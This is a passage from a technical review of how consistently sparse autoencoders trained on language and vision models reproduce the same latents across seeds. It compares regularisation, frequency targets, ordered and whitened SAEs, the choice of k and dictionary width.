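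The evidence on reconstruction is indirect. Regularised SAEs often had some of the best trade-offs in a benchmark that included how well the SAE preserves the language model's predictions. Steering also succeeded more often with them, in 13.0% of attempts compared with 6.3% without regularisation. But that comparison covers only latents with a valid explanation, and 115 of the 300 regularised latents sampled had none.

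### Limiting how often each latent activates

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) sets target activation frequencies for latents, which most SAEs leave to training. It divides the latents into ten equal groups, with targets ranging from 10% of tokens in the first group down to 0.1% in the last. The aim is for common and rare features to go to different groups.

Gradient descent trains the weights but leaves the encoder biases alone. Every 50 steps, a separate rule compares the measured frequency $f_i$ of latent $i$ with the target $p_g$ of its group:

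$$b_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b_i - \gamma_-\, r_i,\; -1) & \text{if } f_i > p_g, \\ \min(b_i + \gamma_+\, \bar{r}_g,\; 0) & \text{if } f_i < 10^{-6}. \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the latent's largest recent input to its activation function, set to zero if negative, and $\bar{r}_g$ is the average of the nonzero $r_i$ in the group. The factors $\gamma_-$ and $\gamma_+$ set the step size. Overactive latents become harder to activate, and nearly dead ones become easier to activate. A latent between the two limits keeps its bias, so the target is more like an upper limit than an exact setting.

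Chen and colleagues compared three runs with different random starts on the output of the layer-26 MLP in Qwen2.5 1.5B, using 100 million tokens. They counted how many latents had a close decoder match in both other runs, at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. Frequency groups agreed better than TopK in all four comparisons, and the L1-penalised baseline agreed better than both in three of them.

The gain over TopK is usually smaller than with an L1 penalty, but reconstruction was comparable to TopK and clearly better than with the L1 penalty at the same number of active latents. HierarchicalTopK offers a similar compromise on GPT-2.

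However, the test covers only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents (about 200 or 33 in a dictionary of 66,000), ranked by how strongly or how distinctively they activate. Chen and colleagues found that more distinctive latents tend to be more consistent, so the tested latents are probably among the easiest to reproduce. The rule for inactive latents should keep more of the dictionary alive, but Chen and colleagues do not report a count of live latents.

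### Putting the latents in order

A Matryoshka SAE requires a few nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on their own. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend this to every possible cut-off:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\, \Big\| x - \sum_{i \le \ell} z_i\, d_i \Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight on keeping only the first $\ell$ latents. The first latent matters for every cut-off and the last for only one, so the loss favours putting the most useful latents first.

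Fixing the order cannot by itself raise PW-MCC, because the matching step already ignores order. But the loss that fixes the order can also rule out other equivalent solutions. In a linear autoencoder without sparsity, the usual loss determines only the space that the decoder vectors span. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams showed in 2014 that a loss over all cut-offs determines the individual principal components if the decoder vectors are also constrained to be perpendicular.

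Wang and colleagues first tried ordered SAEs on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, where some features were much more common than others. Across ten seeds, ordered SAEs had an average matched cosine similarity between runs of 0.66, compared with 0.57 for TopK, and reconstructed the data better. During training, they froze latents one by one, starting with the first, which they did not do on language models. In a second synthetic test, modelled on one by Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as the best baselines but reconstructed the data worse.

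On Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs had a lower average matched cosine than Matryoshka SAEs over the whole dictionary. Their first latents agreed better across seeds, but the advantage over the Matryoshka variant with randomly chosen groups disappeared between the first 1,024 and 2,048 of the 4,096 latents. On Pythia 70M, this advantage disappeared at about 128 latents, and the variant with fixed groups was more consistent than the ordered SAE. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed slightly worse, so the Gemma comparison used checkpoints with similar losses.

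These results are weaker than they may look, because Matryoshka is an easy baseline to beat. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it scored 0.16 below BatchTopK on Gemma, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with plain TopK on language models. Their method is useful for getting a short list of reproducible latents, but there is no sign that it makes a whole dictionary more consistent.

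When two ordered SAEs started from the same weights but trained on different text collections, their average matched cosine was 0.8 and their latents stayed in almost the same order. Wang and colleagues think the later latents hardly move from their initial weights. If so, later latents trained from different seeds would keep different random directions, which may explain why they match poorly across seeds. Some may count as alive while contributing little, which a count of live latents would not show.

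### Whitening the reconstruction error

The squared error treats all directions in activation space alike, so training concentrates on the directions in which activations vary most. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, which suggested to them that these latents lie in directions to which the loss gives little weight. They therefore trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with a different measure of the error $r = \hat{x} - x$:

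$$r^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\, r, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\lambda$ here is a small constant that prevents extreme weights. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary squared error. At $\alpha = 1$ it is nearly the same as first rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, which is called whitening.

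Suppose two directions have variances of 100 and 1, ignoring $\lambda$. Failing to reconstruct the first adds 100 times as much to the loss as failing to reconstruct the second when $\alpha = 0$, 10 times as much when $\alpha = 0.5$, and the same amount when $\alpha = 1$. Low-variance directions therefore have more influence on where latents go as $\alpha$ increases.

Raising $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered explained variance. Part of this drop is expected, because explained variance is based on the ordinary squared error, which the SAE no longer minimises. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to substitute the reconstruction for the model's activation.

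Whitening therefore increases stability but reduces explained variance. Changing the design involves the same tradeoff, but pooling latents from several runs does not. The evidence on whitening comes from one model, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not report how whitening affects the number of live latents. This evidence gives little reason to prefer whitening to a more stable standard design.

### Consistent dictionaries and consistent codes

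All the results so far concern the weights. Someone who uses an SAE to explain what a model represents on a particular token also needs different runs to activate matching latents on that token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a perfectly consistent dictionary does not guarantee consistent sparse codes, their term for the vectors of latent activations $z$.

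Their proof uses a dictionary with more vectors than a plane needs. For example, suppose that two runs both learn these four:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = \frac{(1,\, 0.5)}{\sqrt{1.25}}, \quad d_4 = \frac{(0.5,\, 1)}{\sqrt{1.25}} .$$

With $k = 2$, one run can reconstruct the activation $(1, 1)$ as $d_1 + d_2$, and the other as $0.745\,(d_3 + d_4)$. Both reconstructions are exact and PW-MCC is 1, but the runs have no active latent in common. Dictionary consistency is enough for someone who only wants a set of steering vectors, but not for a monitor that raises an alarm when a particular latent activates.

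Nelson and colleagues measure code consistency by pairing the latents with the Hungarian algorithm and then comparing active latents token by token. The score is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They test three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time:

1. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ activations with the largest absolute values, including negative ones. One latent can then represent a direction and its opposite, for which TopK needs two.
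2. A penalty discourages overlap between latents that compete on the same token. It takes the $2k$ latents with the strongest responses to the token, a set $S$, and penalises $\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$. In the example above, this would push $d_3$ and $d_4$ away from $d_1$ and $d_2$.
3. A multistep encoder refines the code five times, using the previous code to correct the next one.

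The identifiable SAE is AbsTopK with the penalty, and a second version of it uses the multistep encoder. All the SAEs had $k = 40$ and an auxiliary loss to discourage dead latents, though the paper does not report how many latents stayed alive. The seed controlled both the initial weights and the rest of training.

| Design | Pythia: error | Pythia: PW-MCC | Pythia: code overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: PW-MCC | DINOv2: code overlap |
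|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| Identifiable SAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The first row shows that the two kinds of consistency can differ widely. TopK has a PW-MCC of 0.813 on Pythia, about the same as Song and colleagues' best result, but its code overlap is 0.398, which means that only about 23 of the 40 active latents on a typical token match between runs. Some of this mismatch comes from the dictionary, because latents without a good counterpart cannot have matching activations.

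AbsTopK accounts for all of the identifiable SAE's gain in dictionary consistency. It raises PW-MCC on Pythia by 0.06, which is about the gap between TopK and BatchTopK in Song and colleagues' experiments and far less than the 0.34 between their best and worst designs. The gain in code overlap on Pythia is more substantial, from about 23 matching latents to 31, but there is almost no gain on DINOv2. Reconstruction error rises by 7% on one model and 8% on the other.

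The penalty lowers PW-MCC slightly on both models. It improves code overlap on DINOv2 but reduces it on Pythia. To test whether the encoder was responsible, Nelson and colleagues replaced it with a standard algorithm that chooses latents one at a time for each input. With this algorithm, the penalty raised code overlap on Pythia from 0.398 to 0.472. The penalty thus made the Pythia dictionary better suited to consistent codes, but the SAE's own encoder did not produce more consistent codes.

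Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction error is low enough, competing latents overlap little, and the data are sufficiently varied. The guarantee becomes exact only as the error approaches zero. In practice, lower error did not make runs agree more. The multistep encoder had the lowest error on both models, but also the lowest PW-MCC and code overlap. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation, since the encoder can represent better codes but different runs still converge to different ones.

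## Setting the number of active latents

Raising $k$ in a TopK SAE usually makes runs with different seeds agree less. The decline is gradual over most of the tested range, but in one experiment agreement collapsed at $k = 256$. SAEs with too few active latents can agree on the wrong directions, so a lower $k$ is not always better.

### The trend in TopK SAEs

Paulo and Belrose varied $k$ in their SAEs on Pythia 160M. Both the shared fraction and the average matched cosine fell as $k$ rose, though they show the values only in charts. They take this trend as evidence against feature absorption as the main cause of seed dependence. In absorption, a specific latent (for "lion", say) activates in place of a general one (for words starting with L) that should also activate. This tends to get worse when fewer latents are active, so if it were the main cause, agreement should fall at low $k$ rather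 than rise.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 results, the share of stable latents fell from 61.9% at $k = 32$ to 49.9% at $k = 80$, while the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% (about 870 latents) to 11.8% (about 1,930). The number of unstable latents grows almost in proportion to $k$, with 27 per unit of $k$ at $k = 32$ and 24 at $k = 80$. The four settings show no sign of a range where $k$ can increase without reducing stability.

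Unstable latents matter less on a given token than their number suggests, because they activate rarely. At $k = 64$, Gerasimov and colleagues found that an unstable latent was active on 0.18% of tokens on average and a stable one on 0.44%. Unstable latents make up 10% of the dictionary, but they are therefore only about 3 of the 64 active latents on a typical token.

### ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs

JumpReLU SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer show almost no trend with L0. As L0 rose from 29 to 93, their stable share barely fell and their unstable share ended slightly lower.

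In the L1-penalised ReLU design, the stable share fell by 0.16 points for each additional active latent, compared with 0.14 points for TopK between $k = 64$ and $k = 80$. The ReLU design's unstable share stayed below 1% at both settings, so its trend is weaker than TopK's only in the unstable share. With more active latents, some latents that had reappeared in nearly every run reappeared in most of them, and very few disappeared altogether.

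Two ReLU settings and three JumpReLU settings at one layer can't establish a general rule. Raising L0 in a TopK SAE also changes only the limit on active latents, whereas in ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs it requires weakening the sparsity penalty, which may itself be what makes runs agree.

### The collapse at $k = 256$

Lim and colleagues tested much larger values of $k$ relative to the size of the activation, which has 512 entries in Pythia 70M. The table gives their results for SAEs with 8,192 latents after training on a billion tokens. A latent counts as live if it activated at least 100 times on 1.31 million held-out tokens. The last two columns are derived from the others, assuming nearly all stable latents are live.

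| $k$ | Never active | Live | Stable, of all latents | Stable, of live latents | Live latents active on a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 97.3% | 64.2% | 66% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% | 62% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 16% | 15% |

Between $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the share of stable latents falls by 8.5 points across the whole dictionary but by only about 4 points among live latents. Rarely active latents therefore account for more than half of the overall decline.

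Dead latents don't account for the collapse in stability at $k = 256$, where even the live latents mostly fail to reappear. Lim and colleagues also ruled out two other simple explanations. Fitting a threshold to each $k$ left most of the gap, and near-duplicate latents were rare at every $k$. They conclude that stability falls with $k$ for reasons beyond dead latents.

The counting behind that conclusion is correct, but whatever killed 69% of the latents may also have damaged the rest. All the SAEs used the same learning rate, $10^{-3}$, and the auxiliary loss, which is meant to revive inactive latents, applies to only 512 at a time, when about 5,700 were dead. Training may have failed at this setting. Jedryszek and Crook's unregularised SAEs agreed just as poorly at the same layer with $k = 40$, so poor agreement does not require a high $k$.

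The surviving SAE was also barely sparse. Each token activated 256 of its roughly 1,750 live latents, so an average live latent was active on about one token in seven, which is more often than most concepts occur. Repeating the run with a lower learning rate would show whether the collapse comes from $k$ itself. Until then, 3.4% is a poor guide to the results of using $k = 256$ in other setups.

### When a sparse code is unique

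Song and colleagues base their case for TopK on a theorem about when two runs must learn the same dictionary. It starts from the spark condition, which concerns the codes $z$. Write $W$ for the matrix whose $m$ columns are the decoder vectors. The dictionary satisfies the condition at sparsity $k$ if, for any two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ non-zero entries each,

$$W z = W z' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad z = z' .$$

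In words, no activation has two different descriptions that each use $k$ latents or fewer. This is equivalent to $\operatorname{spark}(W) > 2k$, where the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Columns are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them is zero with weights that are not all zero.

The theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Hillar and Sommer, says that a suitable set of $k$-sparse codes exists for which the dictionary is unique. If two dictionaries both satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activations exactly with $k$-sparse codes, they are the same up to reordering and scaling. For a TopK SAE, this requires:

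- exactly $k$-sparse codes, which the design guarantees
- reconstruction error of zero, or close to it
- an encoder that recovers the code from the activation it produces, so that encoding $Wz$ gives back $z$
- data varied enough to contain the suitable set of codes

The third requirement implies the spark condition. Song and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If two different $k$-sparse codes produced the same activation, the encoder would have to return both for a single input.

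Real SAEs do not meet these requirements. The TopK SAEs on GPT-2 left about 10% or more of the variance unexplained. The data fall even further short, since the theorem's set contains $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes, or about $10^{133}$ for $k = 20$ and 16,384 latents, compared with 500 million training tokens. That many codes are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. In the synthetic test, TopK recovered the true features with a score of 0.97 from only 50,000 points, although the formula gives 940,800 codes. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on language models as evidence of approximate consistency and do not claim a guarantee.

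### An upper limit on $k$

The spark condition also puts a ceiling on $k$, which Song and colleagues do not spell out but which takes only a few lines to derive. Let $d$ be the number of entries in the activation, and suppose that $2k > d$. Take any $d + 1$ decoder vectors. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ linearly independent vectors, so these must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1} c_i\, d_i = 0$$

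for some weights $c_i$ that are not all zero. Because $d + 1 \le 2k$, the terms fit into two groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of at most $k$ each. Moving the second group to the other side gives

$$\sum_{i \in S_1} c_i\, d_i = \sum_{i \in S_2} (-c_i)\, d_i .$$

These are two different codes for the same activation, each with at most $k$ non-zero entries. Unique $k$-sparse codes therefore require

$$2k \le d .$$

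Like the theorem, the argument allows negative activations. If activations can't be negative, the groups have to follow the signs of the weights, so slightly exceeding the limit does not by itself produce such a pair.

Meeting the limit is necessary but not sufficient, since a dictionary can contain dependent vectors at any $k$. The next table applies the limit to the synthetic tests and to the SAEs on Pythia 70M. "Recovery" is the average matched similarity between learned and true directions.

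| Experiment | $d$ | $k$ | $2k \le d$? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, TopK against L1 | 8 | 3 | Yes | Recovery 0.97 |
| Song and colleagues, 80 latents for 800 features | 20 | 8 | Yes | Recovery 0.74, PW-MCC 0.62 |
| Song and colleagues, sweep over $k$ | 8 | 2 to 16 | Only for $k = 2$ and 4 | Best recovery at $k = 8$ |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, low-rank test | 32 | 8 | Yes | 80 features reappear almost always, 20 about a quarter of the time |
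| Lim and colleagues | 512 | 64, 128 | Yes | 64% and 56% stable |
| Lim and colleagues | 512 | 256 | Yes, with equality | 3.4% stable |

The collapse occurs at $k = 256$, which just satisfies the limit because $2 \times 256 = 512$. This leaves no slack for imperfect reconstruction. A standard result on random matrices implies that, for $2k$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, two codes a distance of 1 apart can give activations as little as about $1 - \sqrt{2k/d}$ apart. In 512 dimensions, this minimum is 0.50 for $k = 64$ and 0.29 for $k = 128$. For $k = 256$ it is about 0.002, so very different codes can reconstruct an activation almost equally well. Trained dictionaries are not random, but the calculation shows how ambiguity can build up well before the limit.

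The limit cannot explain the ordinary trend on GPT-2. There, $2k$ was at most 160 in 768 dimensions, yet stability fell at every step.

The low-rank test shows that a dictionary can fail the spark condition well within the limit. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition fails for every $k$ from 2 upwards. SAEs trained from different seeds still found the other 80 features almost every time, but they divided up the plane differently. Because the spark condition applies to the dictionary as a whole, it can't predict which latents will reappear.

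### Setting $k$ below or above the true value

Song and colleagues used synthetic data to test the effect of setting $k$ wrongly. They generated the data from 40 features in eight dimensions, with exactly eight features active in each data point. They then trained SAEs with 40 latents at eight values of $k$ from 2 to 16, with five runs at each value. Recovery of the true features was best at $k = 8$ and fell sharply below that value but more gradually above it.

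Their explanation is that an SAE with too small a $k$ has to merge features or leave some out. If $k$ is too large, the SAE can still represent every feature but may learn near-duplicates, and the seed then affects which ones it uses. They recommend erring on the high side, by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5, when the true sparsity is uncertain.

The $2k$ limit reveals a weakness in the experiment. With eight active features in eight dimensions, the true codes are not unique, because almost any eight of the 40 vectors form a basis and could describe every data point exactly. The true sparsity also equals the dimension, so the sweep can't show which of them caused the peak at 8. Two unrelated sets of 40 directions in eight dimensions would also score roughly 0.7 after matching, which makes success hard to distinguish from chance. Repeating the experiment in 20 or more dimensions, with the same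 eight active features, would be much more convincing.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar result in a cleaner test in *Sparse but Wrong*. They used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlated activations and an average of 11 features active at once, and trained BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5 every latent mixed several features. Perpendicular features always have unique codes, so the errors come from the wrong L0 and not from a failure of the spark condition.

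### Why too few active latents produce mixtures

The mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE with the correct dictionary and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73.

A small example shows where the gain comes from. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be perpendicular features of length one. An activation is $f_1$ alone with probability $1 - q$ and $f_0 + f_1$ with probability $q$, but only one latent may be active. Suppose its decoder vector is $f_1$ tilted by an angle $\theta$ towards $f_0$, and that the encoder picks the best coefficient. The expected error is

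$$(1-q)\sin^2\theta + q\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The slope is $-2q$ at $\theta = 0$, the correct direction, so with any co-occurrence, some tilt reduces the error. The error is smallest where $\tan 2\theta = 2q/(1-q)$. For $q = 0.2$, the best tilt is 13 degrees, which reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.15. With two active latents, the correct dictionary would have no error, so tilting could not improve it.

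When two features rarely occurred together in another of the paper's toy models, the latent for one picked up a negative component of the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started this SAE at the correct dictionary with L0 set slightly too low, at 1.8 instead of 2, and training still moved it away. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error.

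The best tilt depends only on $q$, a property of the data, so two runs with different seeds can both tilt by 13 degrees and match perfectly. An L0 that is too low can therefore make dictionaries wrong without reducing their agreement across seeds.

### Why language-model sweeps mostly run one way

As $k$ rises, the score in the synthetic sweep peaks and then falls, while agreement on GPT-2 only falls, perhaps because the two experiments measure different things. Song and colleagues say that runs agree less when $k$ is too low or too high, but their sweep scored only recovery of the true features. Elsewhere they list high agreement with poor reconstruction as a warning sign that $k$ is too low, which fits the tilt example better.

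A larger $k$ may also reduce agreement between seeds because of what the extra latents describe. With a small $k$, an SAE has to use its active latents for the largest parts of each activation, which are the same for every seed. A larger $k$ lets it describe the smaller parts that remain, and there may be many nearly equivalent ways to do that. Unstable latents have only a weak effect on reconstruction, which supports this explanation, but no experiment has tested it by following individual latents as $k$ changes.

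Song and colleagues found an exception to the one-way trend when they tried $k$ values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs each agreed best across seeds at $k = 20$ on Pythia 160M, but at $k = 80$ on Gemma 2 2B.

The Gemma dictionary was four times as wide and the best $k$ was four times as large, so the average latent was active on 0.12% of tokens in both cases. Perhaps latents in a wide dictionary get too few training examples when $k$ is very small. With two models, a coarse grid and only two seeds on Gemma, the match could easily be a coincidence.

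### The most consistent $k$ may be too low

If low-$k$ SAEs can be consistently wrong, the $k$ with the highest agreement may not be the one that separates features best. Two groups studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Agreement there was highest at $k = 80$, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the right L0 for BatchTopK at around 200.

They have no true features to compare with in a language model, so their estimate is indirect. It uses the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors within one dictionary:

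$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| d_i^\top d_j \right| ,$$

where every $d_i$ has length one. If latents mix in pieces of the same features, their decoder vectors overlap and $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises. In the toy model with 50 features, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose steeply once L0 dropped below about 200. SAEs near that elbow also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a few latents can predict a labelled property of a text.

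The method is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the optimum. At layer 5 of Gemma, the curve was nearly flat for a long stretch above the elbow. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the method alongside other evaluations. There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents appeared to become cleaner while others mixed more, which suggests that the best activation threshold differs between latents.

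JumpReLU can set a threshold for each latent, and its probing results held up much better than BatchTopK's at high L0. Per-latent thresholds might also explain why its stability on GPT-2 changed so little with L0, although the two papers used different versions of JumpReLU.

Dead latents can also distort $c_{\text{dec}}$. Those that stay near their random starting directions are almost perpendicular to everything else, so they lower the average. Lim and colleagues found that similarity within the dictionary fell as $k$ rose to 256, but with 69% of the latents dead, this drop is not evidence that $k$ was still too low. It is safer to compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ on live latents only.

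### Choosing $k$ from a small sweep

A sweep with several seeds can combine these checks:

1. Choose four or five values of $k$, each double the last, and keep $2k$ well below the activation dimension. For a model with 768 dimensions, 20, 40, 80 and 160 would do. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304, the range should extend to at least 320.
2. Train three seeds at each value with the width, data and number of tokens fixed. Five values at 500 million tokens per run would take roughly 33 hours on one H100, by the earlier estimate of training time.
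3. Count live latents and measure explained variance. If many latents die at a high $k$, retrain with a lower learning rate before blaming $k$.
4. Compute $c_{\text{dec}}$ for the live latents and discard values of $k$ below the elbow. If labelled data are available, check the choice with sparse probing.
5. Among the remaining values with acceptable reconstruction, choose the one with the highest agreement between seeds. Report PW-MCC and the share of latents matched above 0.7, for all latents and for live ones.
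6. If the best value is at either end of the range, extend the sweep. Then retrain the chosen setting with new seeds.

If the elbow is unclear, Song and colleagues' advice to err on the high side is sensible, because too low a value did more harm than too high a value in both synthetic experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that an SAE still learned the true features when its L0 started too high and was lowered to the correct value during training, but never fully recovered when its L0 started too low.

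On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, choosing $k$ by agreement alone would give $k = 80$. The fourth step would probably exclude that value and leave something closer to 200, with somewhat lower agreement. The lower agreement is worth accepting if each latent is supposed to stand for one concept. Someone who only needs directions that another run will also find could reasonably stay at 80.

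## Setting the dictionary width

The common claim that wider SAEs agree less across seeds holds only for some models and layers. Even when the percentage of reproducible latents falls as width increases, the number of reproducible latents can rise.

### The claim that wider SAEs agree less

Paulo and Belrose varied the width of TopK SAEs on the layer-6 MLP output of Pythia 160M. As the width grew, both the fraction of latents shared across seeds and the average cosine similarity between matched latents fell. They concluded that SAEs "seem to diverge, rather than converge, with increasing scale".

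EleutherAI, the research group that ran the sweep, describes it in more detail in an earlier blog post. The group trained two SAEs at each width, each on 8 billion tokens, and stopped at 131,072 latents, where the Hungarian algorithm took eight hours and over 300 GB of memory. At that width, more than 30% of latents were still unshared under a looser test, which required only that the encoder and decoder matchings give a latent the same partner.

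At a width of 32,768, EleutherAI's post reports that 53% of latents were shared, while the paper reports 42% for what looks like the same configuration and test. Neither explains the difference. This 11-point gap is a reason not to read much into small differences between widths. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B is even weaker evidence about the effect of width, because the model and the training data changed too.

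The post also suggested feature absorption as an explanation, but in the paper Paulo and Belrose no longer treat it as the main cause. Only the width sweep fits this explanation, since absorption should get worse as an SAE widens. The effects of $k$ and training length were the opposite of what it predicts.

### Results at three widths

Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents (16K, 32K and 65K in the table) on three layers of each of three models.

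| Model and layer | Unstable, 16K | 32K | 65K | Stable, 16K | 32K | 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0% | 6.6% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Pythia 160M, 4 | 13.6% | 10.9% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| Pythia 160M, 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
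| Pythia 160M, 10 | 6.4% | 7.7% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 52.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 54.8% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 62.9% | 50.9% |

Between the narrowest and the widest SAE, the unstable share fell in four settings and rose in five. Layer 4 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of Pythia improved by both measures. In Gemma, the stable share fell at every layer, with the largest drop, 17 points, at layer 18. But even at the largest width, only 2% of latents at that layer were unstable. Most of the drop came from an increase in latents that reappear in only some runs, from 31% to 47% of the dictionary.

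The Gemma and GPT-2 results still conflict when width is measured relative to activation size, as an expansion factor. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries and GPT-2's have 768, so the widest Gemma SAE has an expansion factor of 28, between those of the two narrower GPT-2 SAEs (21 and 43). Over this range, stability declined with width in Gemma but improved with width at layer 4 of GPT-2.

The unstable share at layer 7 of Pythia jumped from 9.6% to 46.8% when the width doubled to 65,536, while layers 4 and 10 showed no similar jump. This looks more like a failed training configuration than an effect of width. Dead latents stuck near their random starting directions would produce this pattern. If about 41% of the dictionary were dead, 10% of the live latents would be unstable and 53% stable, close to the values at half the width. Gerasimov and colleagues do not report how many latents were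 alive at this layer and width, so this explanation is a guess.

### Percentages and counts

A percentage is a poor guide to how many reproducible latents a wider SAE offers, because the dictionary itself has grown. Multiplying the shares by the width gives approximate counts for four of the settings:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16K | 32K | 65K | Unstable, 16K | 32K | 65K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
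| GPT-2, 4 | 5,600 | 11,700 | 25,400 | 3,600 | 5,300 | 5,800 |
| GPT-2, 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 | 1,300 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| Pythia 160M, 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 | 1,000 | 3,100 | 30,700 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 11,200 | 20,600 | 33,400 | 80 | 260 | 1,300 |

The number of stable latents rose with each increase in width in all nine settings, even where the percentage of latents that were stable fell. At layer 7 of GPT-2, quadrupling the width added 49,152 latents, and the dictionary gained about 21,000 stable latents and 2,000 unstable ones. At layer 7 of Pythia, the last doubling was a poor tradeoff, adding 2,100 stable latents and 27,500 unstable ones.

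The number of shared latents falls only if the shared percentage shrinks by a larger factor than the width grows. Paulo and Belrose's figure is 42% at 32,768 latents, so the percentage at 131,072 would have to drop below 10.5% before the wider SAE had fewer shared latents. It is therefore misleading to say that SAEs "diverge" when the percentage falls, because two wide SAEs can have both more shared latents and more unshared latents than two narrow ones.

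Chance matches do not inflate the counts. With four times as many candidates in 768 dimensions, the best cosine expected by chance rises only from about 0.16 to 0.17, far below the 0.7 threshold. Near-duplicate features that match the same feature in the other dictionary could inflate them, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not report their one-to-one matching check separately for each width.

The number of reproducible latents can also grow faster than the number of concepts they represent. Choi and colleagues tracked a "Golden Retriever" latent from the image model CLIP as they widened the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. In ReLU and TopK SAEs, the wide dictionary contained almost the same latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 or 0.98 to the original. With their own encoder-free method, the wide dictionary had six latents for features such as fur, tails and muzzles, with similarities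 of 0.65 to 0.75 to the original. Whether to count these latents as one reproducible concept or six depends on what the dictionary is for.

The number of reproducible latents also doesn't always keep growing with width. Choi and colleagues counted latents with an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in two other runs, at widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. For most SAE designs the number grew slowly or levelled off, particularly on vision models. On CLIP, the widest ReLU SAE had about 4,000 such latents, while their own method had about 9,000 at the same width, so there were more reproducible directions to learn than the ReLU SAE found.

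### Two values for the same GPT-2 setting

For a 16K dictionary at layer 7 of GPT-2, the width table lists 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable, but the comparison of SAE designs lists 52.2% and 9.8%. Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the difference, and they don't give $k$ or the number of runs for the width table.

Both shares are lower in the width table. A difference in $k$, training length or cosine threshold alone is unlikely to explain this, because changing any one of them moves the two shares in opposite directions.

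A different number of runs could change which latents count as stable or unstable. If the width table used 20 SAEs, each latent had 19 comparisons, and a single miss is 5.3% of 19, just over the 5% allowance. A latent would therefore have to reappear in all 19 other runs to count as stable, and in none to count as unstable. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.98 would count as stable 96% of the time under the main experiment's 91-of-95 rule, but only 68% of the time under this one. A latent with a probability of 0.02 has the same chances of counting as unstable. With 21 SAEs, the number in the layer-by-layer sweep, the rule allows one miss and becomes lenient again.

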